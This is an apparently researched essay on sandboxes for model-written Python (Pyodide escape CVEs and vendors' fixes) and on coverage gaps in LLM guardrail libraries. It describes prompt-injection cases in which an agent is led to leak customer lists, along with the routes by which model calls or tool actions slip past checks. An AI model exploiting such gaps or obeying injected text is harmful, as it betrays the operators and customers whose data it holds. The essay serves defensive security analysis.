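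Hugging Face's *smolagents*, the package page for its open-source agent framework, reports that agents that write their actions as code need 30% fewer steps, and so 30% fewer model calls, and do better on difficult benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains that code works better because people designed programming languages specifically to express what a computer should do.

The code is untrusted even if the bookkeeper is honest, because an invoice might contain an instruction for the model to send the customer list to an outside address, and the model might write code that does it. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

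Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, the code format that Figma's plugin sandbox uses. It runs inside a JavaScript runtime, such as a browser or Node.js, and supports popular data-analysis packages like NumPy and pandas. Developers need very little code to embed it in an application and don't have to run a separate Python service or container, according to *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026), a study from the security company Cyera.

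Avoiding containers seems to have been a large part of the appeal. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, promised at the launch of its Pyodide sandbox that developers would need neither Docker containers nor remote execution. A post on Hugging Face's site gave a similar reason for adding Pyodide to smolagents. WebAssembly also appeared to solve the problem that had made pysandbox fail, because it kept the host's objects out of the interpreter running the untrusted code.

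### Seven products with incomplete restrictions

Tokarev and Pearl tested seven products that used Pyodide and published their results on 7 August 2026. The products' developers had added restrictions at the Python level, such as module denylists. In all seven, these restrictions did not cover everything the embedded runtime could reach, so untrusted Python could get into the surrounding JavaScript runtime. Four of the findings received CVE identifiers.

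WebAssembly's memory isolation still worked, but a complete Python interpreter has many more connections to its host than the two functions the chart plugin would need. The developers had restricted Python without fully accounting for these lower-level connections.

The table lists the products by severity score, out of 10. Deno is an alternative to Node.js that blocks access to files, the network and other programs unless the person or program starting it grants permission.

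| Product | Purpose | Host runtime | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Automating work across online services | Node.js | 9.9 | Moved Python to task runners outside the main process |
| Terrarium | Running Python written by users or models | Node.js | 9.3 | Archived without a fix for this flaw |
| Grist | Spreadsheets with Python formulas | Node.js | 9.1 | Moved Pyodide to Deno with restricted permissions |
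| smolagents | Building AI agents | Deno | 8.3 | Removed the WebAssembly option |
| langchain-sandbox | Running Python for AI agents | Deno | No CVE | Archived |
| stlite | Running Python data apps in a browser or on the desktop | Node.js, if the developer chooses it | No CVE | No code change |
| cibuildwheel | Building and testing Python packages | Node.js | No CVE | No code change |

The seven-out-of-seven result shows that developers of quite different products, from spreadsheets to release tools, made much the same mistake. It is not a failure rate for Pyodide sandboxes in general, because after finding the first two flaws, Tokarev and Pearl drew up a checklist and looked for products with the same pattern. They also found other projects that combined Pyodide with Python-level restrictions but did not test all of them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) records a related case outside the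 seven, in the tool MCP Run Python, which did not isolate Pyodide from its JavaScript host at all.

### What the projects changed

The projects' own notices confirm the main responses, but some of the changes were less complete than the table suggests.

n8n's users can write Python to transform data between the steps of a workflow. According to the project's advisory, in Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, version 1.111.0 introduced an optional replacement that runs ordinary Python in a task runner, and version 2.0.0 made it the default. OSV's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) likewise lists 2.0.0 as the first fixed version.

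Tokarev and Pearl describe this as a move to external runners, but n8n also has an internal mode. In external mode, the runner normally runs in a separate container. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process with its own user and group identity, so the operating system does little to isolate one from the other. n8n has deprecated internal mode and plans to remove it, but its documentation still lists it as the default. An error message that a user posted in *Virtual environment is missing error while running Code in Python node* describes internal mode for Python as "intended only for debugging".

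n8n's *Set up task runners* warns that in internal mode, anyone who can edit a workflow could potentially read the database, the encryption key, stored credentials and environment variables. An operator therefore has to choose external mode to get the isolation that Tokarev and Pearl describe.

Researchers later found escapes from the new Python runner's restrictions too. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail*, one flaw could lead to full compromise of the machine running n8n if the runner was internal. If the runner was external, the attacker might reach or interfere with other tasks on it. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting n8n package* (2026) describes another escape, disclosed in June, that let a user who could edit workflows run code in the runner's container. The language-level restrictions had failed again, but operators could now use an external runner as a second barrier.

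Pyodide was one of several sandboxes that a Grist operator could select for spreadsheet formulas. According to the project's own description of the flaw, in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026), Pyodide on Node.js "does not have a useful sandbox barrier". A malicious spreadsheet could run programs on the server once somebody opened it. Grist 1.7.9 runs Pyodide under Deno instead. The project also suggested switching to its sandbox based on gVisor, which places an extra layer between a program and the operating system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when the project disclosed the flaw in January 2026, according to its assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2026-24002*.

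Moving to Deno kept the convenience of Pyodide but made Grist's security depend on Deno's permissions and maintenance. Tokarev and Pearl note that Grist's version allowed access to environment variables, where developers often keep secrets. Cloudflare, the company supporting Deno, has committed to one more year of bug fixes and security updates and then plans to stop developing it, according to a statement quoted by the developer Simon Willison. Deno will remain open source, so other people may take over. If nobody does, Grist's developers will have to find another host runtime.

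Hugging Face removed the Pyodide option from smolagents. The 14 May release, *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026), still listed Pyodide with Deno among its sandboxes. In version 1.26.0, the only options for isolated execution are Docker and three outside services, Blaxel, E2B and Modal.

Cohere, an AI company, maintained Terrarium for about two years before archiving it on GitHub. It had already fixed a separate escape, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in April and which also had a severity score of 9.3. The final release still has the flaw described in the Cyera study, which that fix did not cover.

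LangChain archived langchain-sandbox on 14 January 2026. In the archive notice, it says the package is no longer maintained, advises against using it in production and recommends sandbox services or the code-execution features of model providers. Tokarev and Pearl say that the maintainers archived the package after receiving their report of the flaw, but the notice does not mention a flaw. LangChain may also have had commercial reasons, because two months later it announced its own sandbox service in *Introducing LangSmith Sandboxes* (2026).

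### Why similar escapes did different amounts of damage

Code that escaped from Pyodide had the permissions of the surrounding JavaScript runtime. In Node.js, it could usually do anything the host process could, because the Node.js permission model is off by default. In n8n, that included reading the passwords and access tokens for every service connected to the workflows available to the process. An attacker needed an account that could create or edit workflows, but could then gain far more access than the job required.

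smolagents and langchain-sandbox ran Pyodide under Deno, in a process separate from the application. This could have contained an escape, but smolagents gave Deno permission to start other programs by default, so that agents could use their tools. Escaped code could then start programs too. The documentation for version 1.25.0, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, had promised "strong isolation guarantees" and described the default permissions as the minimum needed for execution. A separate process is a weak barrier if its operator gives it the powers the sandbox was supposed to withhold.

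LangChain had warned users that its sandbox's security depended on the permissions they gave Deno. Tokarev and Pearl report that Deno's setting for starting programs did not control one operation they tested in the sandbox. This is hard to reconcile with their more general statement that Deno's permissions limit what escaped code can do. If they are right about that operation, even carefully set permissions could have left a gap.

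The data and credentials the code could reach mattered as much as its permissions. A developer's test program might hold no secrets, whereas cibuildwheel can run in the same automated job that publishes a software package. A malicious test in that job could steal publishing credentials or alter the package before release, and so affect everyone who installs it. Terrarium ran in a container, which partly contained an escape. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, said the earlier Terrarium escape gave an attacker full administrative powers within the container.

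Several of the affected configurations were not what most users ran:

- **Grist** used Pyodide only if the operator selected it as the sandbox.
- **smolagents** used Pyodide only if the developer chose the WebAssembly option. The default was a local executor.
- **stlite** normally keeps Python inside a restricted browser component. The flaw gave access to the user's machine only if the app's developer turned on a setting that moves Python into Node.js so the app can use local folders.
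- **cibuildwheel** supports Pyodide as an experimental platform, which package maintainers have to request.

Download figures exaggerate how many people were exposed. Tokarev and Pearl cite about 586,000 downloads of smolagents and 750,000 of cibuildwheel in one month, but these include downloads by people who never used Pyodide and repeat downloads by the same person.

### Who has to provide the isolation?

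According to Tokarev and Pearl, the maintainers of stlite and cibuildwheel considered isolation the responsibility of whoever deploys the software, and changed no code. This position is defensible because neither tool is mainly for running a stranger's code. stlite mostly packages apps for the people who wrote them, and the package maintainers who use cibuildwheel already run their own tests with whatever access the test machine has.

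Tokarev and Pearl accept that a library can leave isolation to its users if its documentation clearly states this requirement and the library's limits. They expect more from a product that presents its execution environment as isolated. By that standard, the failures of Terrarium and langchain-sandbox are harder to excuse, because both were built to run untrusted code.

The default executor in Hugging Face's smolagents, LocalPythonExecutor, runs model-written code in the application's own process and restricts which modules and built-in functions the code can use. The documentation for version 1.25.0 called the executor "suitable for running untrusted code". For version 1.26.0, Hugging Face rewrote that sentence in *Python code executors* to say that the executor is "not a security sandbox". The package page also tells developers not to run untrusted code in it.

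The earlier wording was already inconsistent with Hugging Face's own advice. When it released version 1.21.0, Hugging Face said it had blocked calls to some of Python's special methods but warned that the local executor was still not fully isolated. It recommended running untrusted code in Docker, E2B or the WebAssembly option that it later removed.

By then the local executor had entered the same cycle of patches and bypasses as pysandbox and vm2. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes an escape in version 1.14.0 that used allowlisted modules and functions. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes another that depended on incomplete checks of special attributes. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* attributes a third to an incomplete fix for the second.

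Convenience also weakened the restrictions. According to the release notes for version 1.13.0, reproduced in Safety's *Smolagents*, the maintainers debated what should happen when a developer allows a package and decided to allow the packages inside it too. Developers can also add any module to the allowlist. A researcher at NCC Group, a security firm, advised against this and recommended writing a specific, restricted tool whenever an agent needs a database or the internet, so that the agent gets a few chosen powers instead of a general-purpose library.

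*Code Security*, the documentation for a smaller agent framework called KodeAgent, gives similar advice about isolation. It recommends running code on the host machine only during development and using an E2B sandbox otherwise. KodeAgent also has a reviewer component that inspects model-written code and can block it before it runs, for example if the code tries to read environment variables that might hold API keys. The reviewer works much like a guardrail, and KodeAgent's developers still recommend a sandbox in addition to it.

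### How closely do these failures match the earlier ones?

The local executor in smolagents is the closest match to the earlier sandboxes. As in pysandbox, code has reached forbidden functions through allowed ones. The Pyodide products repeated the earlier failure of complete mediation by controlling one part of the runtime while leaving others available. That failure became a serious breach where escaped code also had ambient authority, meaning it inherited access to the host's files and credentials.

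WebAssembly itself fits the pattern less well. Java's and Python's developers could not easily separate untrusted code from the runtime it shared with the host. Pyodide's developers had a working memory barrier, and the products' developers could have made the connections across it much narrower. Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing connections an application does not need, using allowlists for Python modules and restricting the host process from outside. This would be more promising than adding names to a denylist, although somebody would have to review the connections whenever Pyodide changed.

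Some developers still think the approach is worth pursuing. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (June 2026), Willison wrote that WebAssembly looks really promising for plugins and agents. He also released an early version of a sandbox built on MicroPython, a much smaller version of Python. A smaller interpreter should be easier to check, but this sandbox is too new to have a meaningful track record.

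There is less evidence that maintenance work ended these projects. Java's developers explained at length why they could not justify supporting the Security Manager, while Cohere and LangChain archived their sandboxes with no detailed reason in their notices. These developers could drop their sandboxes more easily than Java's could, because by 2026 they could send users to containers or to companies that sell isolated execution as a service.

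Most wrapper guardrails inspect text rather than confine a running program, so an escape from Pyodide is not evidence that a guardrail will misjudge a message. The two problems are connected if the shop also lets its chatbot's model write Python and run it in the chatbot's own process. A customer who gets a harmful request past the guardrail could then use the model to run code in the same process as the guardrail.

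## Which model calls does a wrapper guardrail check?

Complete mediation would require a wrapper guardrail to check everything the application sends to a model and everything the model returns, before anyone acts on it. These libraries cover less than that, according to what their makers publish. Some model calls never go through the wrapper. For others, the wrapper checks only part of the text or finishes checking too late to prevent anything.

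### One request through OpenAI Guardrails

Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot about a delivery and includes a phone number. The developer has replaced the ordinary model client with the guarded one from OpenAI Guardrails and written a configuration file that lists the checks for each stage. OpenAI provides three stages, and the developer can use any combination of them. With all three, the request goes as follows:

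1. The application calls the guarded client much as it would call the ordinary one.
2. Preflight checks run before the library contacts the model. They might mask the phone number or reject the message.
3. The library sends the message to the model and starts the input checks at the same time. One of these might look for a jailbreak, which is an attempt to talk the model out of its rules.
4. Once the model has replied, output checks examine the reply, perhaps for somebody else's email address.
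5. If every check passes, the application receives the reply. If a check finds a violation, the library raises an exception (an error that interrupts the program), and the application has to decide what to tell the customer.

The guarded client supports three methods: chat.completions.create, which requests a reply through OpenAI's older interface; responses.create, which uses the newer one; and responses.parse, which requests a reply in a format the developer has fixed. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the library's introductory page, states more broadly that checks run "on every API call", but the list of methods is a better guide to what the wrapper covers.

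The developer can also undo a check by accident. Chat applications usually resend the earlier conversation with each new message. If the application adds the customer's message to that history before the checks finish, a blocked message stays there and goes to the model on every later turn. OpenAI advises developers to add a message only after it has passed the checks.

If a check fails to run, for example because the configuration names a model that doesn't exist, the library by default carries on as if the check had found nothing. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode and offers a stricter "fail-secure" mode that raises an exception instead. Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" to mean nearly the opposite, refusing access by default. OpenAI's default makes sense for a shop that would rather answer customers without a check than not answer them. But a misspelled model name could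 disable a check for a long time, because the chatbot would still work and customers would have no reason to complain.

### Checks that finish after the model has started

Running the input checks in parallel with the model call saves time. If a check takes half a second and the model takes two seconds, the customer waits two seconds instead of two and a half. But the message has already gone to the model by the time the check finishes, so the library can only withhold the reply.

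This is mostly harmless for a chatbot that only writes replies, because the customer never sees the reply and the shop has wasted only the cost of producing it. It matters more for a check meant to keep private data from leaving the company, which has to run in the preflight stage.

The delay can be serious with agents. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, also runs input checks in parallel by default. Its JavaScript documentation, *Guardrails*, warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a check rejects the input. If one of those tools issued a refund, raising an exception afterwards doesn't reverse it. Developers can make the model wait for the check, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. Only this blocking mode resembles Anderson's reference monitor, which checks a reference before allowing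 it.

Streaming causes a similar problem for output checks. Many chatbots stream their replies, showing the text as the model produces it. By default, OpenAI Guardrails doesn't stream, and the customer sees nothing until all the checks have finished. If the developer turns streaming on, the preflight and input checks still finish first, but the reply then goes to the customer while the output checks run. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* says that forbidden text may appear briefly before a check stops it, and recommends streaming only for low-risk applications.

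An output check on a streamed reply can therefore usefully cut an offensive answer short, but it can't reliably keep a secret, because the customer may already have seen half a password or somebody's address by the time the check stops the reply.

### Agents and their tools

An agent may make many model calls for one request. For example, the shop might use one agent to sort requests and pass refund questions to a second agent that can call a refund tool. In the Agents SDK, developers can attach guardrails to an agent's input, an agent's output or a tool. The table below lists the documented scope of these guardrails, and its last two rows come from a later version of OpenAI's guide.

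| Part of the workflow | Guardrails that run |
|---|---|
| First agent | Input guardrails |
| Agent that produces the final reply | Output guardrails |
| Any agent between those two | No input or output guardrails |
| Function tools, which the developer defines | Tool guardrails, if the developer attached them to that tool |
| Hosted tools, which the provider runs | No tool guardrails |
| Built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches | No tool guardrails |
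| Handoff from one agent to another | No tool guardrails |
| Agent that another agent uses as a tool | No direct setting for tool guardrails yet |

If the shop used only input and output guardrails, it would check the customer's message and the final reply, but not the refund made in between. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. A guardrail attached to the refund tool runs every time an agent calls that tool, and could compare the refund with the price of the order.

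The exclusions include some of the most powerful tools, such as the one for shell commands. For these, OpenAI recommends human approval, which pauses the run until a person or a policy accepts or rejects the action. The run also pauses when the tool belongs to an agent further along the chain. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI also advises developers to enforce separate limits on files, networks and identities, and to refuse the action if the review times out.

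Hosted tools, which run on the provider's servers, are hard for any library in the application to check. A model's calls to them may never pass through the application's process, where the library could intercept them. The older sandboxes did not have this problem, because the process they ran in made every access to the files and connections they guarded.

Guardrails from outside vendors have much the same gaps. *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, from the security company Arcjet, describes adapters that attach the company's checks to tools in the Agents SDK. The adapters don't cover hosted tools, computer and shell tools, agents used as tools, or tools connected through MCP, a standard for linking agents to outside services. The Python adapter adds an entry to the SDK's own tool guardrails, which probably explains why the gaps are so similar.

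OpenAI Guardrails provides its own version of an agent, GuardrailAgent, which sets up some of this automatically. It checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call, and runs the other checks on the agent's input and output. If a tool call fails the check, GuardrailAgent by default blocks that call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. The developer can make the agent stop instead.

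The makers have published these gaps, unlike the missing checks in Java's library. Developers would be wrong to assume that a guardrail on an agent covers everything the agent does, but those who read the Agents SDK documentation can avoid the shell tool or require approval before it runs.

### How other libraries intercept calls

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and the library from Guardrails AI work much like OpenAI's, except that the developer calls a new object instead of a modified model client. The agent framework LangChain uses middleware, which is code that the framework runs at set points in an agent's work. NVIDIA also supplies middleware that runs NeMo's checks, called rails, inside LangChain agents.

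| Library | What the developer does | What it checks | Streamed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | Replaces the model client | Calls through three client methods | Output checks run while the reply appears |
| NeMo Guardrails | Calls an LLMRails object instead of the model | Calls through that object | The user gets each chunk before its check, unless the developer reverses the order |
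| NeMo middleware | Adds it to a LangChain agent | Message text before and after every model call | Not supported |
| Guardrails AI | Calls a Guard object instead of the model client | Calls through that object | Checks about a sentence at a time |
| LangChain's personal-data middleware | Adds it to a LangChain agent | User messages, plus model output and tool results if the developer turns those on | Holds back the last 128 characters |

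NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* notes that switching to its library takes only minimal changes to an application's code. Switching to Guardrails AI is similar, and it supports over 100 models through LiteLLM, an open-source project that gives applications one interface to many providers. For other models, developers can write their own wrapper. Calls to those models then pass through code that the developer has to maintain.

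NeMo's middleware checks more often than the agent-level guardrails in OpenAI's SDK. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* explains that the middleware's input rails run before every model call, not just the first, and its output rails run after every response. But the rails examine only a message's ordinary text, and the details of a tool call are in a separate field. In NVIDIA's example, the rails miss a social security number that a model passes to an email tool in the body of an email. Tool results also skip the input rails, so a malicious result could influence the model's later answers.

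To reduce these risks, NVIDIA recommends checking the final reply. This helps if a bad tool result has affected what the model tells the user, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent. It may also cause false alarms, because a message that only calls a tool often has no ordinary text, and some output rails that rely on a model treat the empty text as a violation. NVIDIA suggests turning output rails off if this happens, but warns that this removes the protection against bad tool results. Similarly, Java developers who granted code AllPermission avoided permission errors but removed the sandbox's restrictions on that code.

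NVIDIA's other connector for LangChain, RunnableRails, supports streaming but checks only the step the developer wraps. A developer building an agent therefore has to choose between checking every model call and streaming the reply.

Streaming also raises the question of how much text to collect before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes a buffer that collects the reply in chunks. Each chunk is checked together with the end of the previous one, so that the check covers text on both sides of the break. By default, the user receives each chunk before it is checked. Guardrails AI's *Streaming* says that checks normally wait for a whole sentence, and that some of the actions a developer can choose for a failed check don't work with streaming.

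LangChain's personal-data middleware instead holds back the last 128 characters of each piece of text until more arrives, so it can detect an email address split across two pieces before sending either part. If a developer adds a detector for something longer than 128 characters, the beginning may be sent before the end arrives. LangChain states this limit in its documentation and advises keeping matches shorter.

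In LangChain's JavaScript package, the personal-data middleware checks user messages by default, but checks model output and tool results only if the developer turns those options on. A developer could add the middleware, test it by typing an email address, see it work and not realise that an address from the customer database would pass unchecked. LangChain also offers human approval, and its example pauses an agent before it emails the team.

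### Checks that the developer has to call

Some guardrail libraries don't intercept anything. *Introducing any-guardrail* describes Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library as a common interface to guardrail models, which classify text, for instance as safe or unsafe. The developer chooses a model, passes it text and gets back a verdict, and the application's own code determines what happens next.

*OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage*, from the library's documentation, describes a check that runs only when the developer calls a function named "validate" on a message. The function returns a score and a field showing whether the message is valid. The field is false if OpenAI's moderation service flags the message or any category scores above 0.5, a threshold the developer can change. The application can still send the model a message that failed the check or was never checked.

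This guarantee is weaker than a wrapper's, but the check can cover text that a wrapper might not examine, such as the arguments of a tool call or a document the application is about to store. The check is also visible in the source code, so reviewers can find it, much as they could search Java code for doPrivileged. A replaced client is easier to overlook because guarded and unguarded calls look almost the same where the application makes them.

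The two approaches overlap. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.21 of NeMo Guardrails list new methods that check messages without asking the model for a reply, so developers can use the library as a wrapper or call its checks directly. A wrapper also works automatically only where a developer has installed it. If an application creates a model client in six places and the developer replaces five of them, calls through the sixth go unchecked.

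### What 95% coverage is worth

Suppose an application makes 100 kinds of model call and its developers route 95 of them through a wrapper. The other five might include an old overnight job and a feature that another team added in a hurry.

Careless mistakes happen regardless of which calls are guarded. If they are equally likely in each kind of call, the wrapper can check 95% of them. If its check recognises 90% of those, it catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all mistakes. Covering the last five kinds of call would raise this to 90%. Improving the check to recognise 95% of mistakes, without covering any more calls, would have a similar effect, raising it to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. The wrapper is therefore already worth having for catching accidents, and covering the last five kinds is one ordinary improvement among others.

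Coverage depends on traffic, so counting kinds of call can make it look much better than it is. If the overnight job bypasses the wrapper and makes 40% of the application's model calls, and each call is equally likely to contain a mistake, the wrapper can catch at most 60% of the mistakes.

An adversary who knows of an unguarded route and can use it will take it every time, and the wrapper will catch none of their requests. Raising coverage from 95 kinds of call to 99 makes no difference if the adversary can still use the one left unguarded.

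The application is a little safer if the adversary doesn't know which kinds of call lack the check. If the adversary tries *k* different kinds at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is 1 − C(95, *k*) / C(100, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

| Kinds of call tried | Chance of finding an unguarded one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 42% |
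| 20 | 68% |
| 50 | 97% |

As with Chen's laborious restrictions, only the first person has to search.

However, many adversaries can't choose which kind of model call their text reaches. A customer who can only type into the shop's chat window has one route to the model, and if the wrapper covers it, they can't use the five unguarded routes. But if the overnight job summarises product reviews, and customers can write reviews, the same customer has a second route with no check on it. The developers therefore need to know whose text can end up in each unguarded kind of call. One gap that is open to the public may be more urgent than five that only staff can reach. Code running inside the process has more choice than any customer, because it can make its own model calls.

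Testing a guardrail's checks won't reveal model calls that bypass them. OpenAI's guide to governing agents describes sending simulated attacks through the same stages as customer messages and using the results to tune the checks. This is a good way to measure how accurately a check judges the text it receives. To find calls that never reach the check, developers need another method, such as searching the source code or comparing the wrapper's logs with the provider's bill.

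### Keeping up with the model client

Coverage also changes over time because wrappers depend on interfaces that model providers design. When providers add new ways to request a reply, new kinds of output or new tools, the wrapper's maintainers have to update it. Public release notes record some of these updates.

| What changed | What the maintainers did | Release |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain reached version 1 and added a new format for reasoning and tool calls | Added support for both | NeMo Guardrails 0.19 |
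| Reasoning models such as GPT-5 rejected a setting that the library sent | Stopped sending it to those models | NeMo Guardrails 0.21 |
| Two outside checking services changed their interfaces | Updated the connections to both | NeMo Guardrails 0.21 |
| Applications wanted streaming with a newer, faster engine for running checks | Added streaming to that engine | NeMo Guardrails 0.22 |
| Streamed replies could contain personal data | Added redaction of streamed text, tool arguments and tool results | LangChain 1.3.2 |
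| A newer safety model gave its verdicts in a form the library didn't parse | Added support for that form | NeMo Guardrails 0.24.1 |

LiteLLM provides the clearest example of a new interface opening a gap. OpenAI's newer Responses interface structures requests differently from the older chat interface, and some LiteLLM guardrails failed to find the text in them. These guardrails had been scanning an empty payload, according to the notes for version 1.91.3, which fixed the problem. A check that receives no text will presumably find nothing wrong. The same fix went into an earlier line of releases, and the notes for version 1.90.4 list eight affected checks, including those from Lakera, IBM and Microsoft's Azure. LiteLLM describes the fix as restoring coverage, which suggests that the guardrails had worked on this interface before. The 1.90.4 notes don't record how long the problem lasted or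 whether it affected any real attack.

Moving a check out of the application's process doesn't remove this kind of maintenance. LiteLLM often runs as a separate server between applications and models, and somebody still has to program its checks to find the text.

Other NeMo checks could also pass without having done their job. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24, the newer engine had counted some checks as passed when it couldn't parse the reply, and a separate message-checking service had returned a pass when the requested checks couldn't run on the messages it received. NVIDIA changed both to report a problem, and made output checks on streamed replies block the text if a check hits an error. These changes move towards the kind of default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and they came after several years of development.

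NVIDIA has also tried to reduce its dependence on changes in outside projects. NeMo Guardrails used to install LangChain automatically and reach models through it. When LangChain moved to version 1, NVIDIA needed a release to catch up, as its *Release Notes* for version 0.19 show. The *Release Notes* for version 0.22 describe a built-in client that talks directly to models with an OpenAI-compatible interface, though Anthropic, Cohere and several others still need LangChain. Changes to LangChain therefore no longer affect most users, but NVIDIA now has to maintain its own client.

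Users also have to update their custom checks when the library changes. Version 0.24 removed an older way for these checks to report their verdicts, and a check that still uses it now causes an error. The error is inconvenient but much safer than silently ignoring the verdict.

OpenAI maintains both its model client and its wrapper, so it should find it easier than an outside project to keep them compatible. Even so, its documentation is inconsistent. The introductory page calls OpenAI Guardrails "production ready", while OpenAI's package page for version 0.2.1 labels it a preview. In that version's example, the application reads the model's answer directly from the response, as it would with the ordinary client. In an earlier OpenAI example, and still in the quickstart guide, it reads the answer from an extra field added by the wrapper. The difference is small, but it means the wrapper hasn't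 always been quite a drop-in replacement for the client.

Wrapper maintainers have a smaller job than Java's developers had, because a model client has only a few methods that request replies. But like vm2's maintainers, they guard an interface that belongs to someone else and keeps gaining features. The record is still short, and release notes include only the problems that maintainers found and chose to list. They are evidence that wrappers sometimes fall behind, but not of how often this happens or how many applications lose protection as a result.

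### Guardrail projects that stopped

Some guardrail projects have already ended. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from the security company Protect AI, had 15 checks for input and 20 for output. Cankurt reports in *LLM Guard* that the last release was in May 2025 and that nobody maintains the toolkit or its models any longer. Ben writes in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that the project was archived on 9 July 2026. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a competing product, so the article's arguments for switching deserve some caution.

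Protect AI also developed Rebuff, a library for detecting prompt injection. According to AppSecSanta, Rebuff's last release was in January 2024, and it was archived on 16 May 2025.

These two projects don't show that wrapper guardrails are too hard to maintain. Both came from the same company, which Palo Alto Networks bought before LLM Guard was archived, and a change of owner can end a project that has no technical problems. There is even less evidence about smaller wrappers. For example, pangea-openai, which wraps OpenAI's client with another company's checks, had its latest release in October 2025, according to PyPI, the main public directory of Python packages. Its maintainers may have lost interest, or it may only have needed no changes.

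Anyone can still install LLM Guard. An application that uses it will keep checking messages with detectors that nobody updates, and its operator may not find out unless they look at the project's page. By contrast, a Java program now stops with an error if it tries to enable the Security Manager.

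## Can a guardrail withstand code that shares its process?

A wrapper guardrail can be a real obstacle to someone who can only supply text, but hostile code in the same process can usually bypass or change it. The table compares five cases, assuming that the guardrail is an ordinary library and that the application keeps its API key in its own process. A forgetful developer can leave the same gap an attacker would look for, despite not being an adversary in the usual sense.

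| Who or what | Can it avoid the wrapper? | Can it alter the wrapper? | Can it use the application's credentials? | Closest earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer who forgets the wrapper | Yes, by accident | Yes, by choosing a loose setting | Yes, as part of the job | Missing checks in Java's library |
| A user or document supplying hostile text | Not if the wrapper covers every route the text can take | No | Only by getting the model to use a tool | Malicious data, which Java's Security Manager was poorly equipped to stop |
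| A model that can act only through checked tools | No | Not unless a tool can change the application's files or settings | Only in the ways the tools allow | Confused deputies in Java's library |
| A model whose code runs in the host process | Yes, unless other restrictions hold | Usually | Usually | Escapes from pysandbox |
| A malicious dependency or plugin | Yes | Usually | Yes | Java programs that granted their libraries every permission |

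### A guardrail with no rules

If a developer forgets to route a call through the wrapper, the guardrail doesn't check it, just as Java didn't check permissions for operations where its developers forgot to add the check. A developer can also install a guardrail without giving it anything to enforce.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of packages for controlling AI agents, is a well-documented example. It checks an agent's actions, such as tool calls, more than its messages, but like a wrapper guardrail it can run as a library inside the application. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit allows every action if the developer loads no policies, and a dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". The toolkit does refuse an action if an error occurs while it is evaluating a policy.

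Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists two similar mistakes. A developer may leave a permissive testing mode on, or may register a tool under a name that their name-based rules don't cover. vm2's denylist had much the same problem with module names.

Periculo, an outside group that tested the toolkit, pointed out these problems. Microsoft recommends a strict mode, which blocks every action that no rule allows, and supplies commands that show which policies are in force. These measures can work well because the developer isn't trying to defeat the check. Strict mode will probably annoy people as Java's policy files did, because legitimate actions fail until somebody writes a rule allowing them.

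### Text without code

A customer typing into the shop's chat window can't replace a function or read an environment variable, and neither can a stranger who writes a document that the model later reads. If the wrapper covers every route their text can take to the model, they can get past it only by wording the text so that the detector misjudges it.

A wrapper guardrail is better suited to defending against malicious data than Java's Security Manager was, because it examines the data itself instead of the permissions of the code handling it.

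Some developers rely on instructions in the prompt instead of a separate check. In its announcement of a specification for agent controls, Microsoft points out that these instructions arrive in the same stream as the user's input, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's text. In Microsoft's test with hostile text, agents restrained only by prompt instructions violated policy at a rate of 26.67%. Microsoft makes an alternative to prompt instructions, and the rate would differ with other attacks, so the exact figure matters less than that the instructions often failed.

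### Permitted calls that add up to a leak

Some developers restrict a model to a fixed set of tools and check every call. *Agent OS Kernel*, the guide to a small project of this kind, describes one function as the only code path that runs tools, so no developer can forget to add the check to a new tool. If the model can only call those tools, this comes close to complete mediation.

Even so, the agent can become a confused deputy. In an example from Microsoft, a policy allows an agent to read a database and post messages on Slack. The agent could read the customer list and post it in a public channel, and the policy would allow both calls.

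Suppose the shop's assistant has these two tools and reads a supplier's email containing an instruction to share the list. The supplier has no right to read the customer database or post on the shop's Slack. The assistant has both permissions, which the shop granted for other purposes, and uses them on the supplier's behalf. At Tymshare, the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and the compiler had no way to specify whose authority a write should use. Likewise, all the assistant's tool calls carry the shop's authority, regardless of whose text prompted them.

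Reviewing tools one at a time won't reveal these combinations. An agent with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs of different tools (20 × 19), and a harmful sequence may need three or more tools. Java's reviewers had a similar problem with operations that were dangerous only when combined.

A check can do better if it considers what the agent has already done. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack token that is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Its Agent Control Specification defines eight points at which an application can consult a policy, including before and after each model call and each tool call. The application supplies a snapshot of the session, which can include earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data. A rule could then forbid posting to Slack after the agent has read anything confidential.

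The specification leaves the application to record the history, put it in the snapshot and carry out the verdict. A rule about confidential documents won't apply to a document that nobody has labelled as confidential.

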